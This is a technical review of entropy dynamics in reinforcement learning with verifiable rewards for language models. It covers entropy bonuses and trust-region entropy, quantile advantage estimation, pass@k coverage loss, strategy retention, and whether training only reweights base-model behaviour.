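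The best average came from positive-advantage reweighting, which Jin and colleagues propose. It multiplies the loss on tokens with positive advantages by a weight between 0 and 1. The weight falls by 0.05 when entropy is below the target and rises by 0.05 when it is above. The method is based on the finding that training on correct responses alone lowers entropy fastest.

Each row is a single run, so differences of a point or two may be chance. This makes the methods hard to rank, but it doesn't reconcile the results with the law, since the final entropies differ by a factor of 60 and the averages by less than 4 points.

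The law therefore describes unregularised runs, in which accuracy seems to rise and entropy to fall along a predictable path for a given base model and set of problems. Once the training method acts on entropy, that path no longer predicts the accuracy the model will reach. Cui and colleagues say the law may not be universal, because other groups saw different entropy patterns with different starting models or with training data the model hadn't generated itself.

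### Why an entropy bonus can fail on long responses

Entropy bonuses are standard in other areas of reinforcement learning, usually with a fixed weight $\alpha$, but they are hard to tune for language models. In the runs by Cui and colleagues, weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect on entropy, and 0.01 made it explode. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy stable but gave no better accuracy than the other settings. A KL penalty towards a reference model also stabilised entropy, but it lowered accuracy.

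Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, blame the size of the vocabulary. A model chooses from about 150,000 tokens, and at most positions only a handful make sense. The bonus doesn't account for whether a token makes sense, and it favours the senseless ones because there are so many of them. Suppose a model is certain of the next token and moves 0.1% of the probability elsewhere. If all of it goes to one alternative, entropy rises by about 0.008 nats. If it is spread evenly over the rest of the vocabulary, entropy rises by about 0.020 nats, so the bonus increases two and a half times as much.

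No single senseless token becomes likely, but the model has to avoid all of them at every position. If the bonus moves a total probability of $\varepsilon$ to invalid tokens, the chance of writing $T$ tokens without sampling one is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^T$$

| Probability leaked per position | 512 tokens | 4,096 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 95% | 66% | 44% |
| 0.1% | 60% | 1.7% | 0.03% |

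A leak that does limited harm in a short answer would ruin nearly every long one.

To test this, Huang, Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with PPO under different limits on response length. On the MATH benchmark, entropy bonus weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 improved accuracy when the limit was 512 tokens, but every weight they tried reduced it when the limit was 4,096 tokens or more. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, the mild bonus helped at 32 tokens but not at 512. The strongest bonus, 0.01, lowered accuracy by 30 points at 32 tokens and by 64.1 points, to almost zero, at 512.

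The formula gets the direction right but overestimates the harm from a small entropy bonus. With an 8,192-token limit and a bonus weight of 0.001, the 1.5B model scored 56.64% on MATH, compared with 57.04% without the bonus, a difference small enough to be noise. The 7B model scored slightly higher with the bonus. One reason may be that a model can sometimes notice and recover from an error caused by a stray token. The reward also counteracts the bonus, because responses that go wrong get negative advantages.

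Huang, Lu and colleagues tested their models with top-p at 0.7, which excludes the least likely tokens, so a small rise in those tokens' probability can't derail a response during the test. During training they sampled from the full distribution, where an unlikely token can still derail a response, so the harm from a mild entropy bonus probably comes from noisier training data.

Their remedy, trust region entropy (TRE), applies the bonus only to plausible tokens. One version uses the two most likely tokens at each position, and the other uses the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to 99%. TRE rescales the probabilities within the set to sum to one and rewards the entropy of the resulting distribution. If one token has 99% of the probability, the second version gives no bonus.

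| Model and task | PPO | PPO with entropy bonus | TRE, 99% set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, MATH | 57.04% | 56.64% | 58.28% |
| 1.5B, Countdown | 64.12% | 63.20% | 66.96% |
| 7B, MATH | 73.52% | 73.66% | 74.27% |
| 7B, Countdown | 72.38% | 72.60% | 75.30% |

The gains are modest, but they appear in all four comparisons. Widening the set lowered accuracy, as the explanation predicts. On Countdown, the 1.5B model dropped from 66.96% to 65.7% when the set covered 99.9% of the probability, and from 66.28% to 65.04% when the fixed-size version used ten tokens instead of two. These comparisons support the vocabulary explanation better than the length experiment does, because they change which tokens get the bonus without changing the length limit.

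In the same experiments, KL-Cov beat plain PPO by 0.3 to 2.4 points. However, Huang, Lu and colleagues applied its penalty to the top 20% of tokens by covariance, at least a hundred times the share that Cui and colleagues used, so they tested a rather different method.

### When entropy rises too far

Clip-higher can raise entropy too much. Wu and colleagues saw what they call entropy explosion when they trained Qwen3-8B-Base with DAPO: entropy rose sharply between steps 10 and 80 and then stayed high and erratic, while accuracy stopped improving after about step 100.

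High entropy didn't mean varied reasoning in this run. At step 20, the tokens at uncertain positions included a range of words such as "wait" and "perhaps". By step 80, they were mostly formulaic words such as "so" and "let". The model was still uncertain at many positions, but often about how to phrase a routine step.

It is less clear whether the high entropy caused the plateau. Accuracy also levelled off in the run without clip-higher, where entropy didn't explode. And when Wu and colleagues lowered the upper clip from 0.28 to 0.2, the AIME 2024 score fell from 39.7% to 32.3%, so the setting with too much entropy was the better of the two. An upper clip of 0.26 gave 40.6%, about the same as 0.28.

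Their own solution, quantile advantage estimation (QAE), replaces the group's average reward in the advantage formula with a quantile. Since each reward is either 0 or 1, so is the quantile. With the default setting, it is 0 if at most 60% of the responses are correct and 1 otherwise.

In the earlier example with 4 correct responses out of 16, GRPO gives the correct ones an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. QAE gives them +2.31 and zero, so on this hard problem the model learns only from the correct responses. On an easy problem with 12 correct responses, the model learns only from the wrong ones, which get −2.31 while the correct ones get zero. About 80% of all responses get an advantage of zero.

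This should keep entropy from either exploding or collapsing. Wu and colleagues found that responses with negative advantages drove most of the explosion, and QAE ignores these on hard problems. On easy problems it ignores the correct responses, which would otherwise push entropy down. They also prove that, for a given problem, no baseline between 0 and 1 moves the next change in entropy further in the stabilising direction than the quantile does. The proof uses the covariance formula, with the same assumptions of small steps and independent logits.

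With clip-higher, QAE raised the AIME 2024 score of Qwen3-8B-Base from 39.7% to 48.2%, a gain of two or three problems out of 30. The gains on AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 were only 2.2 and 0.9 points. Adding QAE to Clip-Cov raised the AIME 2024 score by 3.6 points and the AIME 2025 score by 4.4, but adding it to KL-Cov changed neither score by more than 0.3 points.

An ablation gives some support to the idea that both too much and too little entropy do harm. With the upper clip at 0.28, where entropy tends to explode, ignoring wrong responses on hard problems gave nearly all of QAE's benefit. With the clip at 0.2, where entropy tends to collapse, ignoring correct responses on easy problems helped more. In both cases, the more useful half of the method was the one that counteracted the change in entropy. But each half also changes which problems and responses the model learns from, so entropy may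 not be the only reason for the gain.

### Tasks other than mathematics

When Cui and colleagues trained and tested on code, the law fitted about as well as it did for maths. Jin and colleagues, however, trained only on maths problems and found that the relationship between entropy and accuracy varied across benchmarks. They computed rank correlations between the two on seven benchmarks, and those for the five maths benchmarks ranged from −0.15 to +0.42.

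On LiveCodeBench, models with lower entropy tended to write correct programs more often (correlation −0.89). Plain GRPO, which had almost no entropy left, scored 12.4%, compared with 5.9% for clip-higher and 3.6% for the base model. A single wrong symbol usually makes a program fail, which may be why more predictable models do better when accuracy is averaged over single attempts. On IF-Eval, which tests instruction following, models with higher entropy tended to score better (correlation +0.63).

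Entropy is also hard to control when the model uses tools. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes training a search agent on one or a few GPUs. The agent's entropy collapsed at step 30 in the first version and exploded in the second and third. Clip-higher alone didn't solve the problem in the fourth, and the fifth used Clip-Cov.

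## What does a model lose when its entropy collapses?

In the runs by Jin and colleagues, plain GRPO ended with almost no entropy and scored about as well as methods that kept ten times as much. But those scores measure single attempts. If a model's attempts at a problem are nearly all alike, further attempts add little, so any harm from low entropy should appear in pass@k at large $k$, also called coverage, which is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in many attempts.

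### How accuracy can rise while coverage falls

Suppose a test has two problems, A and B, and training makes the model much better at A but nearly eliminates its rare successes on B.

| Model | Success on A | Success on B | pass@1 | pass@7 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30% | 2% | 16.0% | 52.5% | 93.4% |
| Trained | 90% | 0.01% | 45.0% | 50.0% | 50.5% |

With one attempt, the 60-point gain on A outweighs the 2-point loss on B. With many attempts, both models are almost sure to solve A, so the comparison depends on B. The base model is ahead from $k=7$ onwards.

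GRPO can easily get no training signal from a problem like B. With 16 samples, the base model has a 28% chance of solving it at least once. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero, and B's success rate changes only through updates made for other problems. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), four training methods stayed at a 0% success rate on a task that the base model never solved, even though two of them scored intermediate steps and trained for about five times as long. All four learned a version of the task that the base model solved about 20% of the time before training.

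*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that most updates go to problems where they can't increase coverage, but still sharpen the policy. If $p$ is the chance of success in one attempt, expected coverage over $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. Raising $p$ from 0.1% to 0.2% lifts pass@256 from 23% to 40%, but raising it from 30% to 90% leaves pass@256 at practically 100%.

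### When does the base model overtake the trained one?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, measured coverage before and after RLVR. For maths, they tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, including the 32B model trained with DAPO. For programming and for maths problems with images, they tested models that had already been instruction-tuned or distilled before RLVR. They drew up to 1,024 samples per problem at temperature 0.6.

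The trained models led at small $k$, but the base models generally overtook them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at $k=128$. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven.

The group also tracked one GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, using 821 test problems from Omni-MATH, the source of the training data, and 500 from MATH500.

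| Training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 450 steps, the model solved about 43 fewer of the Omni-MATH problems in 256 attempts than the base model. But most of the accuracy gain came in the first 150 steps, when coverage had barely changed. In a comparison of models trained with six algorithms, including the 150-step GRPO model, all six had slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on MATH500, and three did on Omni-MATH. For $k$ up to 256, these results don't fit the paper's statement that base models score higher on every benchmark once $k$ is large.

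Low entropy explains only part of the lost coverage. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. On AMC23, raising the temperature from 0.6 to 0.9 increased entropy from 0.22 to 0.47 nats. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. A higher temperature spreads probability over all the alternatives, so it can't restore only the ones that led to correct answers.

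Sampling more responses per problem during training may help. When the group raised the number from 8 to 32, pass@128 improved. For a problem with a 2% success rate, going from 8 to 32 samples raises the chance of at least one correct response from 15% to 48%. But the run with 32 samples was also shorter, which may have helped preserve coverage too.

### Are the lost successes lucky guesses?

A correct answer doesn't prove that the reasoning behind it was sound. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing uniformly would have a 64% chance of guessing the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. If training makes a model stop guessing, pass@k falls even though the model has lost nothing useful.

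*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts a response only if both its answer and its chain of thought are correct. The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with the same model after DAPO training. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model graded each chain of thought several times, and the researchers checked some of its judgements by hand.

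The base model caught up with the trained one on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every $K$ up to 1,024. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The difference was small on MATH-500 and AMC23, and there was no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that Minerva's physics problems and free-form answers were too unlike DAPO's training data.

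They also explain why a reward for answers alone can improve reasoning. Let $p_c$ be the share of responses with sound reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that sound reasoning leads to a correct answer, $\beta$ the chance that unsound reasoning does, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, the average advantages are

$$\text{sound: }\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\qquad\qquad\text{unsound: }\frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

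With $p_c=0.2$, $\alpha=0.9$ and $\beta=0.1$, these are about +1.46 and −0.36. Training favours sound reasoning on average whenever $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, but a response with unsound reasoning and a correct answer still gets the full reward. After 180 steps of the paper's DAPO run, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those correct responses still contained flawed reasoning.

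Guessing probably doesn't account for all of the base model's advantage. Yue and colleagues read the correct responses to the hardest problems that each model solved. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, with easily guessable problems removed, the base model had one for 5 of 6 problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. The base model also overtook the trained one in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

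The AIME counts are small and come from a 7B model, so they don't contradict the 32B result. A possible weakness in that result is the automatic grader, which requires reasoning to be complete as well as accurate and might reject a terse but valid solution more often than a long one. Mathematicians could test this by grading the same 32B responses blind.

### Can longer training increase coverage?

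*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) claims that RLVR can expand what a model can solve if training lasts long enough and covers enough kinds of problem. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using GRPO with clip-higher, dynamic sampling and a KL penalty. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a penalty towards a fixed reference model eventually outweighs the reward and stalls training. ProRL periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy and resets the optimiser. Wen and colleagues note that ProRL's experiments showed new reasoning patterns but also some loss of pass@k.

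*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with ProRL, retested ProRL. It compared trained models with their starting models on each question, using up to 16,384 attempts, and counted the questions that only one model in each pair solved.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Only by the trained model | Only by the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
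| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2 1B, maths | 761 | 83 | 104 |
| Open Vision Reasoner 7B | 781 | 3 | 4 |

Losses exceed gains in every row. Even two identical models would each solve some questions that the other missed, because a question with a success rate of one in $n$ has only a 63% chance of being solved in $n$ attempts. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses. The imbalances for ProRL and Skywork are far too large to be due to chance, and those for the two AceReason models would be unusual if only chance were involved. The imbalances in the last three rows could easily be due to chance.

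ProRL increased coverage on some tasks, so the claim of expansion holds for those, but the total number of solved questions fell. On three kinds of puzzle, including one graph-colouring task, ProRL stayed ahead at the largest number of attempts shown. On a harder graph-colouring task, it raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but both models solved every question within 2,048 attempts.

The objection about guessing applies here too, since most of the benchmarks check only the final answer. At leg counting, ProRL scored 28% and the starting model 4% with one attempt, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the starting model 40%. The starting model also overtook ProRL at naming family relationships. Both tasks have short answers that a model could get right by chance. On AIME 2024, the starting model led by 93.3% to 83.3% after 8,192 attempts, a difference of three problems,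 and uniform guessing would almost certainly find any AIME answer in that many attempts.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with DAPO and, separately, with supervised fine-tuning. On Minerva, DAPO scored 40.81% with one attempt and supervised fine-tuning scored 36.03%. With 256 attempts, supervised fine-tuning scored 66.91%, the base model 63.24% and DAPO 55.15%. Training this model on these problems can therefore increase coverage, but supervised fine-tuning supplies worked solutions, including steps the model might never have sampled.

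### Uncertain tokens, similar answers

The same study shows that token entropy can be a poor guide to variety. The researchers sampled 32 responses per maths question, grouped them by final answer and computed the entropy of the answers. They treated all incomplete responses as one additional answer.

| Model | Token entropy, before → after | Answer entropy, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
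|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 | 54.5% → 65.4% |
| DAPO 32B | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 | 43.0% → 61.3% |

Both models became less certain about individual tokens while their answers became more alike. For the DAPO model, the effective number of different answers fell from about 5.0 to 1.8. This can happen when a model varies its wording or its reasoning but still reaches the same answer. Token entropy and answer entropy can also rank two trained models in opposite orders. Skywork-OR1 had lower token entropy than AceReason-Nemotron 7B (0.16 against 0.23 nats) but slightly higher answer entropy (0.54 against 0.50).

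Better accuracy automatically lowers answer entropy, so a drop in entropy isn't necessarily a loss. If half of 32 responses are correct and the other half all give different wrong answers, the answer entropy is 2.08 nats. If three-quarters are correct and the wrong answers still all differ, it falls to 1.08 nats, even though only wrong answers have disappeared. To find out whether training removed anything useful, one has to separate the variety among correct responses from the variety among wrong ones.

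### Three kinds of variety in one number

Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, make this separation for the entropy of whole responses. Let $p$ be the chance that a response is correct. Then

$$H(Y)=h(p)+(1-p)\,H_{\text{wrong}}+p\,H_{\text{right}}$$

where $Y$ is the response, $h(p)$ is the uncertainty about whether it will be correct, and the other two terms measure the variety within each group. Correct responses can differ in strategy or only in wording. If $Z$ is the strategy, such as solving a problem by algebra instead of by a diagram, then

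$$H_{\text{right}}=H(Z)+\mathbb{E}_Z\big[H(Y\mid Z)\big]$$

The second term is the average variety among responses that use the same strategy. (The paper's full formula also separates correct answers with faulty reasoning. This version assumes there are none.)

For example, a model might solve a problem 25% of the time, using two equally likely strategies with 50 equally likely wordings each. Its wrong responses are spread evenly over 1,000 possibilities, so the total entropy is about 6.89 nats. Suppose training raises the success rate to 75%. If both strategies and all their wordings survive, entropy falls to about 5.74 nats. If one strategy disappears and the other expands to 100 equally likely wordings, entropy also falls to about 5.74 nats. Accuracy and entropy are the same in both cases, but in the second the model has lost a way of solving the problem.

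Average token entropy on a given problem is a weighted average of the entropy of correct and wrong responses, with weights set by how common each is. If wrong responses average 0.4 nats per token and correct ones 0.2, raising accuracy from 25% to 75% lowers the overall average from 0.35 to 0.25, even though neither kind of response has become more predictable.

### Comparing six training methods

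Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B for one pass over 8,000 maths problems with six methods. They used GRPO, DAPO, Clip-Cov, KL-Cov, EP-GRPO (which adjusts advantages according to entropy) and GTPO (which limits the growth of entropy from wrong responses). They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, and ran each method with a single random seed.

To count strategies, the researchers sorted correct responses with sound reasoning by solution method. A model judged the reasoning, and humans audited the sorting. The effective number of strategies is $e^{H(Z)}$, where $H(Z)$ is the entropy of the distribution over solution methods. Retention is this number after training divided by the number before training. For example, going from two equally likely strategies to a 90–10 split gives 69% retention. The table lists results for the 3B model first,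 then the 7B model. Accuracy is for the most probable response to each MATH500 problem.

| Method | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 pass@64 | Strategies retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.6% / 36.0% | 92.8% / 94.8% | 100% / 100% |
| GRPO | 63.8% / 71.8% | 93.0% / 93.0% | 94.2% / 89.6% |
| DAPO | 64.4% / 77.2% | 91.2% / 92.6% | 91.1% / 88.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 65.4% / 72.8% | 93.2% / – | 96.0% / 93.5% |
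| KL-Cov | 62.6% / 68.6% | 93.6% / 94.0% | 94.8% / 92.3% |
| EP-GRPO | 61.4% / 73.2% | 93.2% / 94.8% | 99.9% / 96.2% |
| GTPO | 61.0% / 71.0% | 85.6% / 89.6% | 83.7% / 85.9% |

Methods that kept more entropy were not consistently more accurate. On the 3B model, Clip-Cov ended with one of the lowest entropies and the best average accuracy over five benchmarks, while KL-Cov kept more entropy late in training and scored lower. GTPO's entropy was close to zero a quarter of the way through training, yet it finished with 61.0% and 71.0% on MATH500. These results are consistent with the weak link Jin and colleagues found between entropy and accuracy.

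GTPO's disadvantage appears when the model gets more attempts. Its pass@64 was 7.2 points below the base model's at 3B and 5.2 points below at 7B, the largest drop at each size. It also retained the fewest strategies. The five trained 7B models with a pass@64 score ranked in the same order by strategies retained as by pass@64, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. For the six 3B models, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.81.

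Every trained model in the table had a smaller effective number of strategies than before training, although EP-GRPO reduced it by only 0.1% at 3B. Four of the six 3B models still had slightly higher pass@64 than the base model, so fewer strategies didn't always mean lower coverage.

The 7B model trained with Clip-Cov collapsed in a different way. Its MATH500 accuracy fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000, as responses ran into the length limit and almost none gave a final answer in the required box. Nearly every response was wrong, so there was no difference in reward to learn from. The table uses the checkpoint from step 3,600. The paper also gives an accuracy of 72.8% for that checkpoint and doesn't explain the discrepancy.

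### Where the uncertainty was

Wrong responses had higher token entropy than correct ones at all 12 endpoints that Yu and colleagues compared. This might be because harder questions produce both more errors and more uncertainty, so the group repeated the comparison on questions with at least eight correct and eight wrong responses, which left 40 to 57 questions per endpoint. Wrong responses still had higher entropy at all 12 endpoints, and the confidence interval excluded equality at all but the two GTPO models. We would therefore expect part of the fall in policy entropy from any model that makes fewer mistakes.

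The group also tested the covariance formula for entropy changes. Excluding the failed Clip-Cov run, the formula correctly predicted the direction of 42 of 44 changes between successive checkpoints. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.97, whereas Jin and colleagues had found only weak correlations.

Jin and colleagues estimated the covariance from the advantages of sampled tokens, whereas Yu and colleagues used the actual change in every token's logit, which is known only once the later checkpoint exists. Yu and colleagues' result confirms that the approximation from logits to entropy works well for real models, but it does not show that rewards predict how the logits will change.

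In the models that didn't fail, the top 1% of tokens by covariance contributed 70–99% of the positive covariance in wrong responses and 5–18% in correct ones, though ties made the selected group much larger than 1% for GTPO. This supports the earlier inference that the extreme values come mainly from rare tokens in wrong responses.

### Which losses matter?

It is harmless for a model to stop giving wrong responses because it now solves the problem, or to lose alternative wordings of a finished, correct solution. Yu and colleagues didn't measure the variety within each strategy, so we can't tell from their results how much of the fall in entropy was only a loss of wordings.

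Losing a strategy matters little if another method already solves the problem 90% of the time. But if a rare strategy is the only one that works, a model that loses it can no longer solve the problem. The retention figures are probably more informative about easier problems, because comparing strategies requires several correct responses to the same problem.

The size of the loss also depends on how people use the model. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that repeated attempts are most valuable on problems the model solves only occasionally. To benefit from them, users need some way to recognise the correct attempt, such as a set of program tests. Without one, they might take the most common answer, which would rarely be a correct answer that appears 2% of the time. Someone who samples a single response loses almost nothing when that 2% disappears.

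Preserving entropy at selected positions can improve majority-vote accuracy. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAEC*, reward entropy mainly where the plausible tokens have similar probabilities. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, majority-vote accuracy averaged 41.6% over five benchmarks, compared with 35.5% for GRPO, while average single-response accuracy rose only from 30.3% to 32.7%. Park and colleagues also report better pass@k when they adjust the clips to keep entropy from collapsing.

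Rare successes also matter for further training, because they give the algorithm correct responses to reinforce. In the two-problem example, the base model solves B at least once in 28% of groups of 16 responses, but the trained model does so in 0.16%. These lost successes are then hard to recover with more of the same training, and their absence can limit later accuracy even for people who sample only one response.

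## Does reinforcement learning only reweight what the base model already does?

Many researchers conclude from sparse changes and lost coverage that RLVR only reweights existing behaviours, making some more common and others rarer without adding new ones. *Sparse but Critical* takes this view, with reservations. The argument runs as follows:

1. Training clearly changes the next-token distribution at only a small share of positions.
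2. At most of those positions, the trained model's preferred token was already plausible under the base model.
3. Those few choices produce most of the gain in accuracy.
4. The trained model's responses are less varied than the base model's.
5. Training therefore selects among existing behaviours and doesn't create new ones.

The changes were sparse in all the models tested, but they could be sparse even if a model had learned something new. A model that had learned a new proof technique would still finish words, copy numbers and close brackets as before, so most of its predictions would stay the same. According to *Sample Where You Struggle*, sharpening a base model's distribution mathematically, without any training, also changes it mainly at a few clusters of high-entropy positions.

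Reinforcement learning mostly promotes tokens the base model already finds plausible, though DAPO rarely promotes very unlikely ones. Cross-sampling supports the claim that a few token choices produce the gain, although the trained model has to find the positions and supply the tokens. Zhang and colleagues point out that their mixture of two models doesn't show that training creates lines of reasoning unavailable to the base model, but it doesn't rule that out either.

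The loss of variety supports the argument less than it seems to, because a model can lose some behaviours while gaining others. ProRL, for example, gained some questions, though it lost more. Much of the lost variety may also be superficial. In 16 responses to an AIME problem, Zhang and colleagues' base model wrote an average of 15.6 different openings (the first 300 characters), and the trained model wrote 3.2. The number of different final answers fell much less, from 9.4 to 8.0.

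Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion depends on what it means for a behaviour to exist already in the base model.

### Three senses of "already there"

In the weakest sense, a base model can already produce a response if it gives that response a probability above zero. Every possible text meets this condition, because the softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. Even a model that chose uniformly from 150,000 tokens would write any given 1,000-token proof with a probability of about $10^{-5176}$. Yu and colleagues note that training therefore concentrates probability and generally doesn't remove responses altogether.

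A stronger sense requires each token to be plausible given the text before it, which the measurements of rank and base probability test. The strongest sense requires the base model to produce the response, or another that solves the problem, within a realistic number of attempts. Pass@k tests this for correct answers.

A response can be plausible at every step and still be out of reach, because the probabilities multiply:

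$$\pi(y\mid q)=\prod_t \pi(y_t\mid q,y_{<t})$$

With SimpleRL, cross-sampling changed an average of 38 tokens per response on AIME 2024. If the base model chose each of those 38 tokens with probability 0.2, it would choose all of them with probability $0.2^{38}$, or about $3\times10^{-27}$. At a billion responses per second, it would take more than 11 billion years on average to produce one response with all 38.

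This is also why small differences between the trained and base models add up over a response, as in the earlier formula for the KL divergence between whole responses. If training raises each of the 38 probabilities from 0.2 to 0.8, the response becomes $4^{38} \approx 8\times10^{22}$ times more probable.

However, many different wordings may work, so the model doesn't need to reproduce a particular one. Suppose a problem has 38 decision points, and a response succeeds only if it makes an acceptable choice at each one. The chance of success then depends on the total probability of all the acceptable choices at each point.

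| Probability of an acceptable choice at each point | Chance of solving the problem |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | $3\times10^{-27}$ |
| 0.5 | $4\times10^{-12}$ |
| 0.8 | 0.02% |
| 0.9 | 1.8% |
| 0.95 | 14% |

The base model in the cross-sampling experiment already scored about 8% on AIME 2024, so acceptable solutions to some of the problems were easy to reach. A model with a 0.5 probability of making an acceptable choice at each step would never solve the problem in practice. If training raised that probability to 0.95, the model would succeed about one time in seven. Each change would only reweight plausible tokens, but together they would produce an ability that the base model lacked in practice.

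The model couldn't learn this through RLVR on the 38-step problem, because it would never sample a correct response to reinforce. It might learn it from shorter problems. On a problem with five such decision points, the base model succeeds 3% of the time, so a group of 16 responses has a 40% chance of containing a success.

### The optimum of KL-regularised training

The clearest mathematical case for reweighting comes from training with a KL penalty. If $R(y)$ is the reward for response $y$ and the base model is the reference, training maximises

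$$J(\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y)R(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y)}$$

To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for the reward gives $R(y)=\beta\log\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y)\big)+\beta\log Z$. Substituting it into the objective gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

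The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is at least zero, so the optimum is $\pi=\pi^*$. This is the base distribution multiplied by $e^{R(y)/\beta}$ and rescaled, so it is literally a reweighting.

With rewards of 1 and 0, every correct response gets multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$ before rescaling. A base success rate of $p$ becomes

$$p^*=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

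For $\beta=0.1$, the factor is about 22,000, enough to raise a success rate of one in a million to about 2%. For *DeepSeekMath*'s value of 0.04, it is about 70 billion. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 0.001, it is about $10^{434}$, so even a response with a probability of $3\times10^{-27}$ would become almost certain if it were the only correct one. These factors don't describe the actual runs exactly, because the runs standardised the rewards and the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run replaced the reference model every 400 steps. But they show that the form of the optimum barely limits what a trained model can do. In practice, the limit is that the algorithm can reinforce only the responses it samples.

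The formula also predicts that training preserves variety among correct responses. Every correct response to a problem gets the same factor, so all the strategies that worked would survive in their original proportions. The success rate also wouldn't fall on any problem. Real runs do lose strategies and coverage of some problems. These losses must come from how training falls short of the optimum, for example because it uses few samples and because all problems share the same model weights.

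DAPO has no KL penalty, so any policy that always answers correctly is optimal, whether it keeps every strategy or only one.

### Selecting reasoning patterns

Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same mathematics to ways of solving a problem. In their theory, a model first picks a reasoning pattern $r$, such as verifying each inequality before moving on, and then produces an answer. Each pattern has a success rate $s(r)$, which they assume stays fixed during training. The optimum is then

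$$\pi^*(r\mid q)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(r\mid q)\,e^{s(r)/\beta}$$

Suppose a model uses pattern A 25% of the time, with a success rate of 60%, and pattern B 75% of the time, with a success rate of 50%. With $\beta=0.01$, training would raise A's share to 99.99%. Accuracy would rise from 52.5% to 60% and stop there, because each pattern's success rate stays fixed.

This near-total concentration on one pattern depends on success rates being fixed. If training can also improve the answers within each pattern, the general optimum applies, and for small $\beta$ each pattern's share is proportional to its original share times its original success rate. A would then have 29% and B 71%, and both would nearly always succeed.

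The experiments only partly support the assumption. Chen and colleagues used PPO to train models on a simplified version of the Countdown puzzle, on long arithmetic expressions and on hard maths problems. They sorted the responses into patterns, mostly with the help of another language model. They estimated each pattern's success rate by giving the model the start of a response that followed the pattern and letting it finish. After training, the models favoured the more successful patterns. Each pattern's success rate stayed about the same in some cases, most clearly on Countdown, but not in all. The researchers also say the pattern labels need further validation.

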